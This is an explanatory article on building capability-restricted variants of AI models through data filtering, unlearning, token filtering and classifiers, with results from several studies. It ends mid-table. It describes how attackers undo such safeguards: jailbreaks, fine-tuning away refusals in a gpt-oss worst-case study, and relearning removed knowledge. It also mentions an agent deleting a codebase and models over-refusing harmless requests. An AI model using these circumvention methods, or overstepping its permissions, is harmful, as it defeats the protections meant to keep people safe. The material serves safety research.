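# Deliberately handicapped variants of capable AI models

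## What a deliberately handicapped variant is

A deliberately handicapped variant is a version of an AI model that lacks some knowledge, skill or permission because its developer chose to omit, remove or block it. One reason to do this is that the leading AI models are general. The same model that writes software can explain how viruses infect cells and search a company's network for security holes, so anyone who gets access for one job gets the other abilities too. By making several versions with different gaps, a developer can make most of the model's usefulness widely available and reserve the riskier abilities for where they are needed.

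A company that uses a coding assistant to maintain its billing software does not need the assistant to know virology. The developer can therefore supply a model that writes code as well as the original does but fails at questions about how to grow a dangerous virus. This model is a *variant*, a version that differs from the others in what it can do or is allowed to do. A *handicap* is a capability or permission that the developer deliberately removed, withheld or blocked, in this case virology. The model's *capability profile* is the list of what it has and lacks, here strong programming and ordinary conversation but no virology. A vaccine laboratory would want a profile that includes virology. Virology is *dual-use*, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. If it were purely harmful, the developer could remove it from every version and would not need variants.

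### How a model is made and where a handicap can enter

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units. It stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between those units. These strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and a training program sets them automatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment to which over 100 experts contributed, divides a model's development into stages. Developers first collect and clean a vast number of examples from across the internet. The model then learns to predict text in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training. The program compares the model's guess at what comes next in a passage with the actual text, and adjusts the weights to make the right guess more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base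 model that has broad information but is not specialised for any particular task.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to make the model favour answers that people rate highly, or to prepare it for a speciality such as radiology. Training a model on another model's outputs is called *distillation*, and some researchers have passed on strong abilities this way with as few as 1,000 examples. At deployment, the developer builds the model into a product with a chat window, web access, filters and other software. ChatGPT, for example, is the system around the model GPT-5. Customers normally send requests to such a system over the internet and never receive the model's weights. Anyone can download and modify the weights of an *open-weight model*.

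A developer can introduce a handicap at any of these points, starting with the training data. *Data filtering* removes chosen material before the model sees it, so that the model never learns it. *Unlearning* is further training meant to erase knowledge the model already has. *Gradient routing* falls somewhere between the two. It steers knowledge of a subject into its own part of the network during training, so that the developer can cut that part out afterwards. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that the developer can then keep the model both with and without that part, and deploy each version according to its use and the trust it requires.

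Other handicaps don't change the model's weights. A *classifier* is a separate system that labels requests or answers and can block them. The developer may also use a *fallback*, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Under *trusted access*, vetted users get a variant with some handicaps removed. The same weights can therefore serve as two variants, as with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2026.

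Permissions are separate from knowledge, so a copy of a model may have the knowledge needed to delete a database but no access to one. Under the principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security, each program gets only the access its task requires. The rule matters more now that AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2025, one such agent accidentally deleted a software company's entire codebase. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites this accident as a reason to limit how agents can act on the world.

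According to that research agenda, which came out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, risk tends to rise with a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence, and a system that combines all three is the hardest to control. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is easy to control because it is highly intelligent in only one narrow domain and has no autonomy. A robotic lawn mower is also easy to control because it has autonomy but little generality or intelligence. On this view, a handicap reduces one or more of these properties: the coding assistant without virology has less generality, a copy without network access has less autonomy, and a small model for simple questions has less intelligence than its larger counterpart.

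### Capability control as a goal of its own

Most developers deal with dangerous capabilities during alignment training, the stage that makes a model follow human intentions and values. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this confuses alignment with capability control. They define capability control as interventions that set and enforce limits on what a model may do, so that neither an ordinary user nor an attacker can bring out a forbidden capability. They sort the methods into three layers. The data layer covers filtering and other choices about training data. The learning layer covers changes to the model's weights or internal activity, including unlearning and refusal training. The system layer covers classifiers, instructions, monitoring and limits on tools.

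They argue for separating the goals because only one of them depends on context. A well-aligned model adjusts to its situation, since an explanation that suits a classroom may be wrong, or even illegal, elsewhere. Attackers exploit this flexibility by presenting a harmful request as a lesson. This is one form of *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Capability control sets limits that apply in every context. For example, detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal would be out of bounds for everyone, whatever reason they gave.

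Such a rule seems too strict for dual-use knowledge, since a vaccine researcher may have good reasons for wanting it. Developers can avoid this problem by making the limit absolute in one version and leaving it out of another. The developer then judges the context once, when deciding who gets which version, instead of leaving the model to judge it in every conversation. This approach still depends on someone making that decision well.

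Siddiqui and colleagues also argue that a developer who treats capability control as a by-product of alignment may concentrate on the training stage and neglect the data before it and the guardrails after it. They conjecture that capability control causes most of the performance loss usually blamed on alignment, and they point to models that refuse harmless requests. This remains a conjecture because current training pipelines entangle the two processes, which makes the source of the loss hard to isolate. If it is right, a variant without the control would be meaningfully more useful to the trusted users who receive it.

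For the cases ahead, the most important distinction is between removing a capability and suppressing it. A suppressed capability is still in the weights, but the model doesn't show it under ordinary conditions. Classifiers and refusal training suppress capabilities, by design or in practice. Data filtering and unlearning could remove them, but unlearning has a poor record. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, states that existing unlearning methods tend to suppress hazardous knowledge, which later fine-tuning readily recovers. Data filtering depends on finding nearly all of the relevant material, and a developer who misses some must do another training run. System-level blocks can offer firm guarantees in some cases, particularly over tools, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the blocks. *Position* therefore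 recommends combining layers.

One objection is that a fully aligned model would never misuse its capabilities, so separate control would be redundant. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that context-sensitive judgement will always be open to clever reframing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* refers to a competition that identified over 60,000 exploits against 19 production AI systems, which shows that present safeguards fail. This supports the reply less than it seems to, because production systems often combine alignment training with classifiers, and the failures may be evidence against both.

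The other objection is that knowledge in large models is too interconnected to cut out. Unwanted capabilities overlap with wanted ones, which is called *entanglement*, so removing one damages the other. The position paper accepts that perfect removal may be impossible, but argues that making a capability expensive to recover still stops most realistic attackers, who have limited money and skill. It is sensible to judge removal by how expensive the capability is to recover, rather than by whether recovery is possible at all.

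### Drexler's specialists and Casper's scoped models

The idea is older than today's language models. Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, deliberately assumes a difficult situation in which AI systems can improve AI systems without limit, nobody can read what these systems contain, commercial pressure ensures that people will use them anyway, and no full solution to controlling them is ready. Drexler wanted an interim, low-risk way to get superhuman problem-solving from such technology.

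The proposal begins by turning the power of self-improvement to an unusual task. Instead of asking an AI system to make another one smarter, the developer asks it to make one as small as possible, on condition that the result can still learn whatever it is taught. Drexler writes the step as an operation:

Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI

The first term is the system that does the rewriting, the second is the system it rewrites, and the third is the standard for success. MDL stands for minimum description length, the size of the most compact description of a system. Facts take up space. If the tests measure performance only after a course of study, the facts can go and the ability to learn has to stay. The result resembles an infant, who knows no words of any language and can learn all of them. (This is a different operation from distillation in the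 current sense, which copies a teacher model's behaviour into a student.)

Drexler then controls what the empty learner learns, which he calls knowledge metering. One copy might study theorem proving and another the design of hypersonic aircraft, each from a curriculum that people have checked and that includes only as much language, politics or geography as the subject requires. Each task can also start from the same saved state, so that nothing learned in one task carries over to the next. The developer links specialists together to handle broader work. In Drexler's example of an engineering system, one component talks with the user and another turns the conversation into a formal physical description. Separate components generate and test designs from that description, and they need almost no information about people.

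Drexler expects knowledge withheld from a system to stay missing, because much knowledge is an accident of history and cannot be worked out from first principles. A learner that has never met any Chinese, for example, cannot deduce a Chinese dictionary. The argument is strong for vocabulary and much of biology, and weaker elsewhere. Drexler admits that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a capable system could infer from ordinary samples of knowledge about the world, and that safe specialists could form an unsafe whole when combined. Competition is a further difficulty, since a rival willing to skip metering its systems' knowledge would have an advantage. Drexler's report assumes strong pressure to apply AI and lists the costs and delays of safeguards among its open questions.

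Drexler's starting point also differs from the way developers build models now. The scheme needs learning ability that can be separated cleanly from knowledge, but in language models the same pretraining run supplies both. It does so "essentially indiscriminately", as Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a related proposal called STEM AI, a powerful model confined to science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Such a model would not need to represent human minds, and without a good picture of how people think, it would be much less able to trick them. Hubinger named competitiveness as perhaps one of the biggest obstacles, because confinement to technical problems could severely limit the model's uses. But cures for major illnesses or advances in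 nanotechnology might be worth more than anything a general model could offer. A subtler drawback is that a model kept from thinking about people cannot help align other AI systems with them, so it could speed up technology, including AI, without advancing safety research.

In late 2023, Stephen Casper (posting as scasper) argued in *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* that language models in high-stakes settings should know only what their intended application requires. Such a model need not be narrow, since its application may require a great deal. Casper's main reason was that developers cannot foresee every failure, and a model that lacks a capability cannot misuse it, even in a situation nobody thought to test. He distinguished passive scoping, which leaves a model unable to do anything except its task, from active scoping, which targets particular subjects. For the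 coding assistant, passive scoping would remove poetry, history, and virology, while active scoping would remove only virology.

Casper himself raised the main doubts about curated training data. Models can probably learn harmful things from data that looks benign, and a tightly curated model might not be smart enough for many of the uses people want. A commenter on the post gave an example of the first problem, saying that a model might learn to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons from ordinary computer science and biology textbooks, which a filter would not flag. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, suggested "switchable scoping", in which the developer turns categories of behaviour on and off for each request, which comes close to having a family of variants inside a single model.

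One worry is that a broadly competent model will recover what its developer left out. An often-repeated example is GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents. Rathi and Radford recount that users could get basic French out of it, although French appeared in the data only as stray phrases inside English pages. This is good evidence that filters have to catch small fragments, but much weaker evidence that a model can rebuild a subject from related material, because the training data did contain some French. Models may still be able to rebuild missing subjects, and this probably becomes more likely as they reason better. Siddiqui and colleagues treat it as an unsolved problem for every method that works on the model itself. They assign it to the system layer, where a filter can still catch the harmful answer however the model arrived at it.

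Whether a handicapped model loses customers to rivals depends on whether those customers notice the handicap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive, but also that users very often do not need state-of-the-art intelligence for their requests. A billing department that never asks about viruses loses nothing if its assistant cannot answer such questions, provided that the assistant programs as well as before. If the handicap has also made the programming worse because the two capabilities are entangled, the department has a reason to buy from someone else.

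### Misuse and misalignment

People propose handicaps for two purposes, and a variant that serves one may do little for the other. The first is to stop people from misusing a model. Several developers report that they can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, and criminals have already used AI to automate cyberattacks. The handicap has to work against users who want something harmful and will try different wordings, or who have the weights and will fine-tune them. Useful handicaps for this purpose limit a model's ability to help with weapons, break into computers or produce abusive images.

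The second purpose, which Drexler and Hubinger mainly had in mind, is to limit the harm from a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues something other than what its developer intended. Hacking skill is a concern for both purposes, but the other capabilities at issue are different. They are understanding people well enough to manipulate them, acting outside the assigned task and, as the researcher Thomas Kwa added beneath Casper's post, the model's ability to improve itself, alter itself or escape.

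This difference affects design. Trusted access is a reasonable answer to misuse, because a vetted virologist is unlikely to build a weapon, but it doesn't stop a model from misbehaving on its own. Similarly, a classifier that detects harmful requests can miss an agent that does damage while carrying out an innocent one. Withholding a permission from the model limits the damage in either case.

### Two tests for a handicap

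A variant has to stay handicapped and still be useful. To measure this, researchers divide what a model can do into a *forget set*, the material the variant should be bad at, and a *retain set*, the material it should stay good at. For example, Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from their models while keeping biology. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in because the models were too small to show dangerous abilities. The forget set consisted of medical articles. The retain set consisted of biology papers, which were the closest to medicine, and papers from physics, philosophy and other fields.

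The simplest measurement is how well a model predicts such text. For a passage of N tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A higher loss means worse prediction. A good variant has a much higher loss than its unhandicapped sibling on medical text and nearly the same loss on biology. Because filtering acts directly on this quantity, Rathi and Radford also gave their largest models examination questions and asked them to answer common health queries in their own words. On a question with four options, guessing scores 25 per cent, so a variant near that figure shows no sign of knowing the subject.

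The first test compares the variant's performance on the retain set with the unhandicapped model's. Neighbouring subjects matter most, since entanglement will damage them before it affects distant ones such as poetry or tax law. Casper suggested a thorough version that uses a set of textbooks and a matching set of exams. The model unlearns one textbook at a time and takes every exam after each round. Only the score on the exam that matches the unlearned textbook should collapse.

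The second test measures performance on the forget set before and after *elicitation*, which means prompting or fine-tuning a model to try to bring out a capability it seems to lack. Suppose that two variants both score 26 per cent on a virology exam. After brief fine-tuning on a few hundred virology questions, one scores 28 per cent and the other scores 80 per cent because it already had the knowledge. The *relearning cost* is the amount of fine-tuning data or compute needed to restore a removed capability. The natural comparison is with the amount needed to teach a model that never learned the subject, because any model can learn virology from enough textbooks.

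Elicitation takes many forms besides fine-tuning. A tester can ask questions in a language that is rare in the training data, use known jailbreaks, or give the model research papers to see whether it can work with them. The tester attacks the whole system when the handicap is a classifier, and looks for a route to whatever the copy should be unable to reach when it is a limit on permissions. A failed attack proves less than a successful one, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible. Siddiqui and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a method for certifying that a capability is truly absent.

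## Models trained without the dangerous material

Data filtering relies on the idea that a model that never read about a subject should have little knowledge of it for an attacker to extract. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest public tests of this idea. Most of the researchers work at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or the UK AI Security Institute. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models. Earlier safeguards for such models usually failed within several hundred fine-tuning steps (small adjustments of the weights).

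### How the filter works

The researchers targeted "biothreat proxy knowledge" rather than real weapons information. The term covers published facts about virology and laboratory technique that are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what the maker of a biological weapon would need. WMDP-Bio, an existing multiple-choice test of such facts, comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects, which the team used as examples of what to remove.

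The team first built a list of suspicious terms. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, read 15,231 of the papers and picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. In a second pass, it dropped any unrelated to biological risk. The team then compared the target papers with papers on general biology and kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its appearances were in the target papers. This left 6,178 terms. Some are predictable, such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola, but others, such as "bioinformatics" and "in situ hybridisation", are common in harmless biology.

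A simple program then searched every training document for these terms. About 92 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data. The rest could go to a second stage, a classifier that sorts documents by subject instead of matching words. The team made it by fine-tuning ModernBERT, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents. They had another model rewrite scientific papers as lectures, exams and articles, so that the classifier would recognise the same knowledge in other forms found on the web. Building and running both stages took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the main model.

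The strictest version of the filter omitted the optional second stage and discarded every document with two or more listed terms.

### What the filter throws away

Two numbers describe the quality of a filter. *Precision* is the share of discarded documents that really were target material. *Recall* is the share of all target material that the filter caught. On a test set of 30,330 documents, of which 10,809 were target material, the word search had a precision of 44.02 per cent and a recall of 98.21 per cent. In numbers of documents, this means roughly:

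- target documents caught: 0.9821 × 10,809 ≈ 10,616
- all documents discarded: 10,616 ÷ 0.4402 ≈ 24,116
- harmless documents discarded: 24,116 − 10,616 ≈ 13,500
- target documents missed: 10,809 − 10,616 ≈ 193

About 56 per cent of what the word search discards is harmless. In the real training data, the search removed 8.42 per cent of some 410 million documents, or about 35 million.

The harmless share of those 35 million is probably higher than 56 per cent, because a third of the test set was target material and a much smaller share of the web is. When the team added the classifier and set it to discard only documents it rated more likely than not to be target material, the filter removed 0.94 per cent of the data. If that is close to the true share of target material, about eight in nine of the documents that the word search discarded were harmless.

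O'Brien and colleagues accepted that their filter would discard some harmless documents, because a model can learn from any dangerous ones the filter misses, while web text is plentiful enough to replace most of what is wrongly removed. They made up the shortfall by training the filtered models twice on some of the remaining text. But the wrongly discarded documents mostly use the vocabulary of biology and medicine, so the loss affects the users most interested in those subjects.

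### Testing the filtered models

The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, varying only the filtering. Each model took about five days to train on 128 specialised chips, and the contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000. A developer who filters data has to pay for a separate training run for every capability profile, which is affordable at this size but a serious obstacle for the largest models.

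Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, against 25 per cent for guessing. The team therefore removed 405 questions that three other models could all answer correctly from the answer options alone. They also made a second version that measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice.

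| Filter | Biothreat questions, options shown | Biothreat questions, options hidden | MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word search only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word search, with the classifier added for the last stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when the options were hidden, but still scored nine or ten points above chance when the options were shown, perhaps because some questions still contained clues to their answers. The general scores hardly changed. The small rise in the last row comes mostly from one test of predicting the final word of a passage, and is probably noise.

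The team then tried to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the target papers, which took 17 hours on two chips. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those added safeguards, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This matters for customers who adapt a model to their own business, because they could undo a safeguard without meaning to.

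The test favoured the attacker because the fine-tuning material included papers used to write the exam questions. A real attacker would have to find or write suitable material. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. In other respects, the result is modest. Seventeen hours on two chips is little computing, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands. The models were also weak for their size, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50 per cent on the original WMDP-Bio test. Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger open-weight model, scores 72 per cent on it.

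O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether teaching a model false biology would protect it better than teaching it none. They had another model rewrite the target papers with the facts changed, but adding these versions to the training data brought no clear benefit and often raised the biothreat scores. They then tested smaller models from another research group, which had filtered toxic and otherwise harmful writing out of the training data. Those models were only slightly harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour and were easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the data but fails for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to obey, which a model can pick up from almost anything.

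### Giving the knowledge back in the prompt

A filtered model lacks certain facts, but it can still understand a text that contains them. To see how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the summary, which contained the answer. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well on the open-book version.

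Filtering dangerous material out of training data has a serious weakness now that many AI products can search the web. A search tool finds a relevant page and puts its text into the prompt, which gives the model the information that the filter removed. Filtering could prevent this only by also removing the model's ability to read and reason, which would make it useless for everything else.

The team had more success by adding circuit breaking, further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Models with both safeguards resisted answering even when given the summaries. But none of the defences worked when the team fine-tuned the models before giving them the summaries.

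O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person can find it too, so the model adds little. That is fair for a single fact on a public page, but language models are good at explaining difficult text, so the argument is less convincing for a beginner who can find twenty specialist papers and can't understand or combine them.

The same weakness can be useful to a developer who keeps the weights private. The team suggests that a company could train one filtered model and offer it in two variants, connected to a database of dual-use research for trusted users and without the database for everyone else. A vaccine laboratory, for example, would get virology information from the database, and the company could withdraw access at any time.

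### Filtering at Anthropic and OpenAI

Several large developers say they filter dangerous material, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none explains precisely what it removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked. "They are incredibly secretive," Stella Biderman, who came up with the idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025). Soon afterwards, Anthropic published its own filtering experiment.

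Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered documents. At what they call a medium model size, accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. They describe this as a reduction of 33 per cent, because they count only the part of the score above guessing:

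(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Filtering left about two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. It did not significantly reduce performance in general knowledge, programming, prose, or harmless chemistry and biology. However, the unfiltered model had so little knowledge that the experiment is weak evidence about capable models. Chen and colleagues left to future work whether fine-tuning or prompting could restore the knowledge.

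Chen and colleagues compared six classification methods on documents that a model had written for the purpose, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions on what to flag did best. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used it to double-check what a small fine-tuned classifier had flagged. The small classifier alone reduced the model's knowledge of weapons, but with the second check, the filter no longer reduced it and even increased it slightly. They think the artificial test documents differed too much from real training data, which means a developer can't choose a filter by its test score alone. The surest check is to train a model on the filtered data and examine it.

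In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight gpt-oss models, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered their training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, reusing filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets by about half.

Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. They first rewarded the larger model for complying with harmful requests, which nearly eliminated refusals without harming its general abilities. Then they trained it on biology problems and gave it a web browser. The released model scored zero on detailed questions about creating biological threats because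 it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the experts' score of about 20 per cent.

The altered gpt-oss did worse on practical laboratory problems. One test asked models to diagnose errors in 52 procedures that scientists had written from their own work and never put online. No model reached 36.4 per cent, the score needed to rank in the top fifth of the experts. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that it stayed below the company's "High" risk level, at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

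The filtering may have had little to do with this. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been filtered in the same way. Effective filtering should have made gpt-oss worse at biology than o4-mini, but it was no worse. Half of the biology in a large dataset is still a lot of training material. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, removed nearly all of its target material and found a clear effect. The two OpenAI models presumably differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't rule out a small benefit from filtering.

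Most of the altered model's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. The browser's contribution fits the open-book result, since a model that can look things up depends less on what it remembers. Wallace and colleagues did not train the model on the documents that the filter removed, which would be the most direct attack on a filter, but they list this as a possible source of further gains.

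### Filtering words instead of documents

All these filters keep or remove whole documents. If a news story about a hospital's finances contains one paragraph on treating sepsis, the filter must either keep that paragraph or remove the whole story. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

The researchers tried two ways to keep a model from learning medicine. In *loss masking*, the model sees the medical words, but training ignores its predictions of them, so it gets no practice at producing them. In *removal*, training also ignores these predictions, and a blank placeholder replaces each medical word. Loss masking keeps the sentences readable, but the model may learn something about medicine from seeing the words in context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

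Single words are hard to label because a word like "virus" means different things in medicine and computing. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one theme. They found 600 features related to medicine and marked the words that strongly activated at least two of them. They also marked neighbouring words that activated any of these features, to catch all of a phrase like "insert the catheter" and not only its last word. This method was too slow for the full training data, so they used its labels to train a much smaller classifier, which labelled the rest.

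Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Token filtering did less damage to biology knowledge than document filtering did for the same damage to medical knowledge. The effect of token filtering also grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. One filtered model answered a common health question with the claim that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

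The growth with size is encouraging, since the models that worry people are far larger than these. But larger filtered models needed less medical text, as a share of their original training, to catch up with an unfiltered model, so their resistance to fine-tuning fell in relative terms. Resistance fell even faster with size in models that had gone through unlearning after pretraining, and at the largest size token removal withstood 13 times as much fine-tuning as unlearning did.

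Token filtering also affects how a variant responds to questions about the missing subject. Ideally, the model declines them rather than inventing answers. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. Models with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models only had to learn to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The same models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily make them treat two missing subjects differently.

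### Pushing the model away during training

Filtering a subject out of the training data leaves a model without practice in it. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi of EPFL, a Swiss university, also train the model to be bad at the subject. They too use medicine as a stand-in for dangerous material.

They began with document filtering and removed the most medical documents, up to 20 per cent of all tokens. Most of this material they discarded, but they kept the most medical part, equal to 5 per cent of the original data, to use against the model. Ordinary training changes the weights so that the loss, or prediction error, goes down. After every 50 ordinary steps, DETER takes one step in the opposite direction on medical text. In simplified form, the two steps are:

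ordinary step: new weights = weights − η × (gradient of the loss on permitted text)

suppression step: new weights = weights + c × η × (gradient of the loss on medical text)

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. η is the size of an ordinary step. For suppression steps, c multiplies that size by three in the biggest model and by five in the others. The ordinary steps between suppression steps repair much of the damage to other subjects.

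Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, they found:

| Method | Medical tokens needed to catch up | Compared with document filtering | Added loss on medical questions | Added loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1× | 1.27 | 0.44 |
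| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5× | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4× | 4.09 | 0.59 |

The last two columns show the models before the attack. The unlearned model appeared to have the least medical knowledge, but it regained that knowledge after only slightly more fine-tuning than filtering alone required. DETER's effect lasted far longer, and it harmed biology knowledge less than unlearning or token filtering did. Its advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion.

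Training programs keep a running record of recent gradients and use it to choose the next step. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate records for the ordinary and the suppression steps, which made a surprisingly large difference. A single shared record ruined the model's knowledge of biology. It also made the model seem to have forgotten much more medicine, but the model recovered nearly all of the difference within the first few steps of fine-tuning, so a developer who measured only the score before an attack would have chosen the worse method.

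DETER's protection is still weak in absolute terms. An attack using 2.09 million tokens, equal to 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining data, overcame it, and medical papers are free to download. On medical exam questions, its lead over token filtering disappeared by the end of a longer attack. Glarou and Jaggi have not yet combined the two methods. Classifier mistakes also do more harm than in ordinary filtering, because the model can be trained to get the content of a misclassified harmless document wrong.

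Document filtering failed here after 100,000 tokens but withstood 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, probably mainly because the two teams measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions about specific facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical writing on average. A model can get better at that prediction by picking up the vocabulary and phrasing of medical papers, long before it knows which drug treats which disease. The two teams also filtered out different subjects. Medicine is so large that a filter misses a good deal of it, and a model that already knows some medicine has less to relearn. The amount of training needed to restore a capability is therefore meaningful only together with the test used to decide when it has returned.

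### What medicine can stand in for

Medicine is a convenient substitute for dangerous knowledge in experiments, since small models can learn it and harmless exams already exist. These experiments are good evidence about which of two methods is better, since the task is the same for both, and about how a method's results change as models grow.

Experiments that remove medical knowledge are poor evidence of how much protection a method would give against a real weapon-maker. An attacker can easily find enough medical text to restore what was removed. Material on weapons is much scarcer, so in this respect the experiments probably make filtering look weaker than it is. But scarcity also makes filtering harder, because the filter has to find a few dangerous documents among hundreds of millions, with few examples to learn from.

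A bigger uncertainty is whether a dangerous capability consists of facts. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs to plan, adapt published methods and work out why an experiment failed. Models with 1 billion parameters reason too poorly to show whether a larger model could do this with the ordinary biology that a filter leaves in. WMDP-Bio can't show this either, because it tests knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a project. Other dangerous subjects may also be more entangled with useful knowledge than biology is with medicine. Anthropic has warned that some dual-use capabilities may be impossible to separate cleanly from general knowledge. Hacking is a likely example, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one.

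## Capabilities suppressed after training

Modifying a finished model costs far less than training a separate model on filtered data for each variant. A developer can suppress virology in one copy and hacking in another within hours, and can respond to dangers that testers discover after training. Labelling is also easier, because filtering requires classifying every document in the training data, while unlearning requires only samples of the unwanted subject. But the finished model already contains the knowledge, and further training may hide it without erasing it.

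### Scrambling a subject with RMU

In 2024, unlearning looked like a good way to make such variants. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing it. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and O'Brien and colleagues later used its biology part to test their filtered models. The first release had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of something dangerous, and removed anything too sensitive to publish.

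They removed 122 biology questions for that reason and kept them as a private test. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is good evidence that scores on the public questions are a fair proxy for knowledge of more dangerous facts.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) corrupts a language model's activations whenever the text is about the unwanted subject. Activations are the long lists of numbers, one list per token, that each layer of the model computes and passes to the next layer.

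The developer keeps an unchanged copy of the model for comparison, chooses a fairly early layer and draws a random direction u, which stays fixed. Each training step then uses two pieces of text. The first comes from the forget set, which here consists of biology papers or hacking material. Training pushes its activations at the chosen layer towards a large multiple of u:

forget loss = average over tokens of ‖new activations − c × u‖²

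The other piece comes from the retain set, here Wikipedia articles. Training keeps its activations close to those of the unchanged copy:

retain loss = average over tokens of ‖new activations − original activations‖²

The program adjusts the weights to reduce the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. The number c sets how large the corrupted activations become, and α sets how strongly training protects everything else. Later layers can't use the oversized, meaningless activations. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice, but Li and colleagues found that the effect came from the size of the activations, regardless of their direction.

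RMU takes little compute because it changes only a small part of the model. Li and colleagues changed only layers five to seven of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, in at most 500 updates. The table shows accuracy before and after RMU, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general exams) |
|---|---|---|---|
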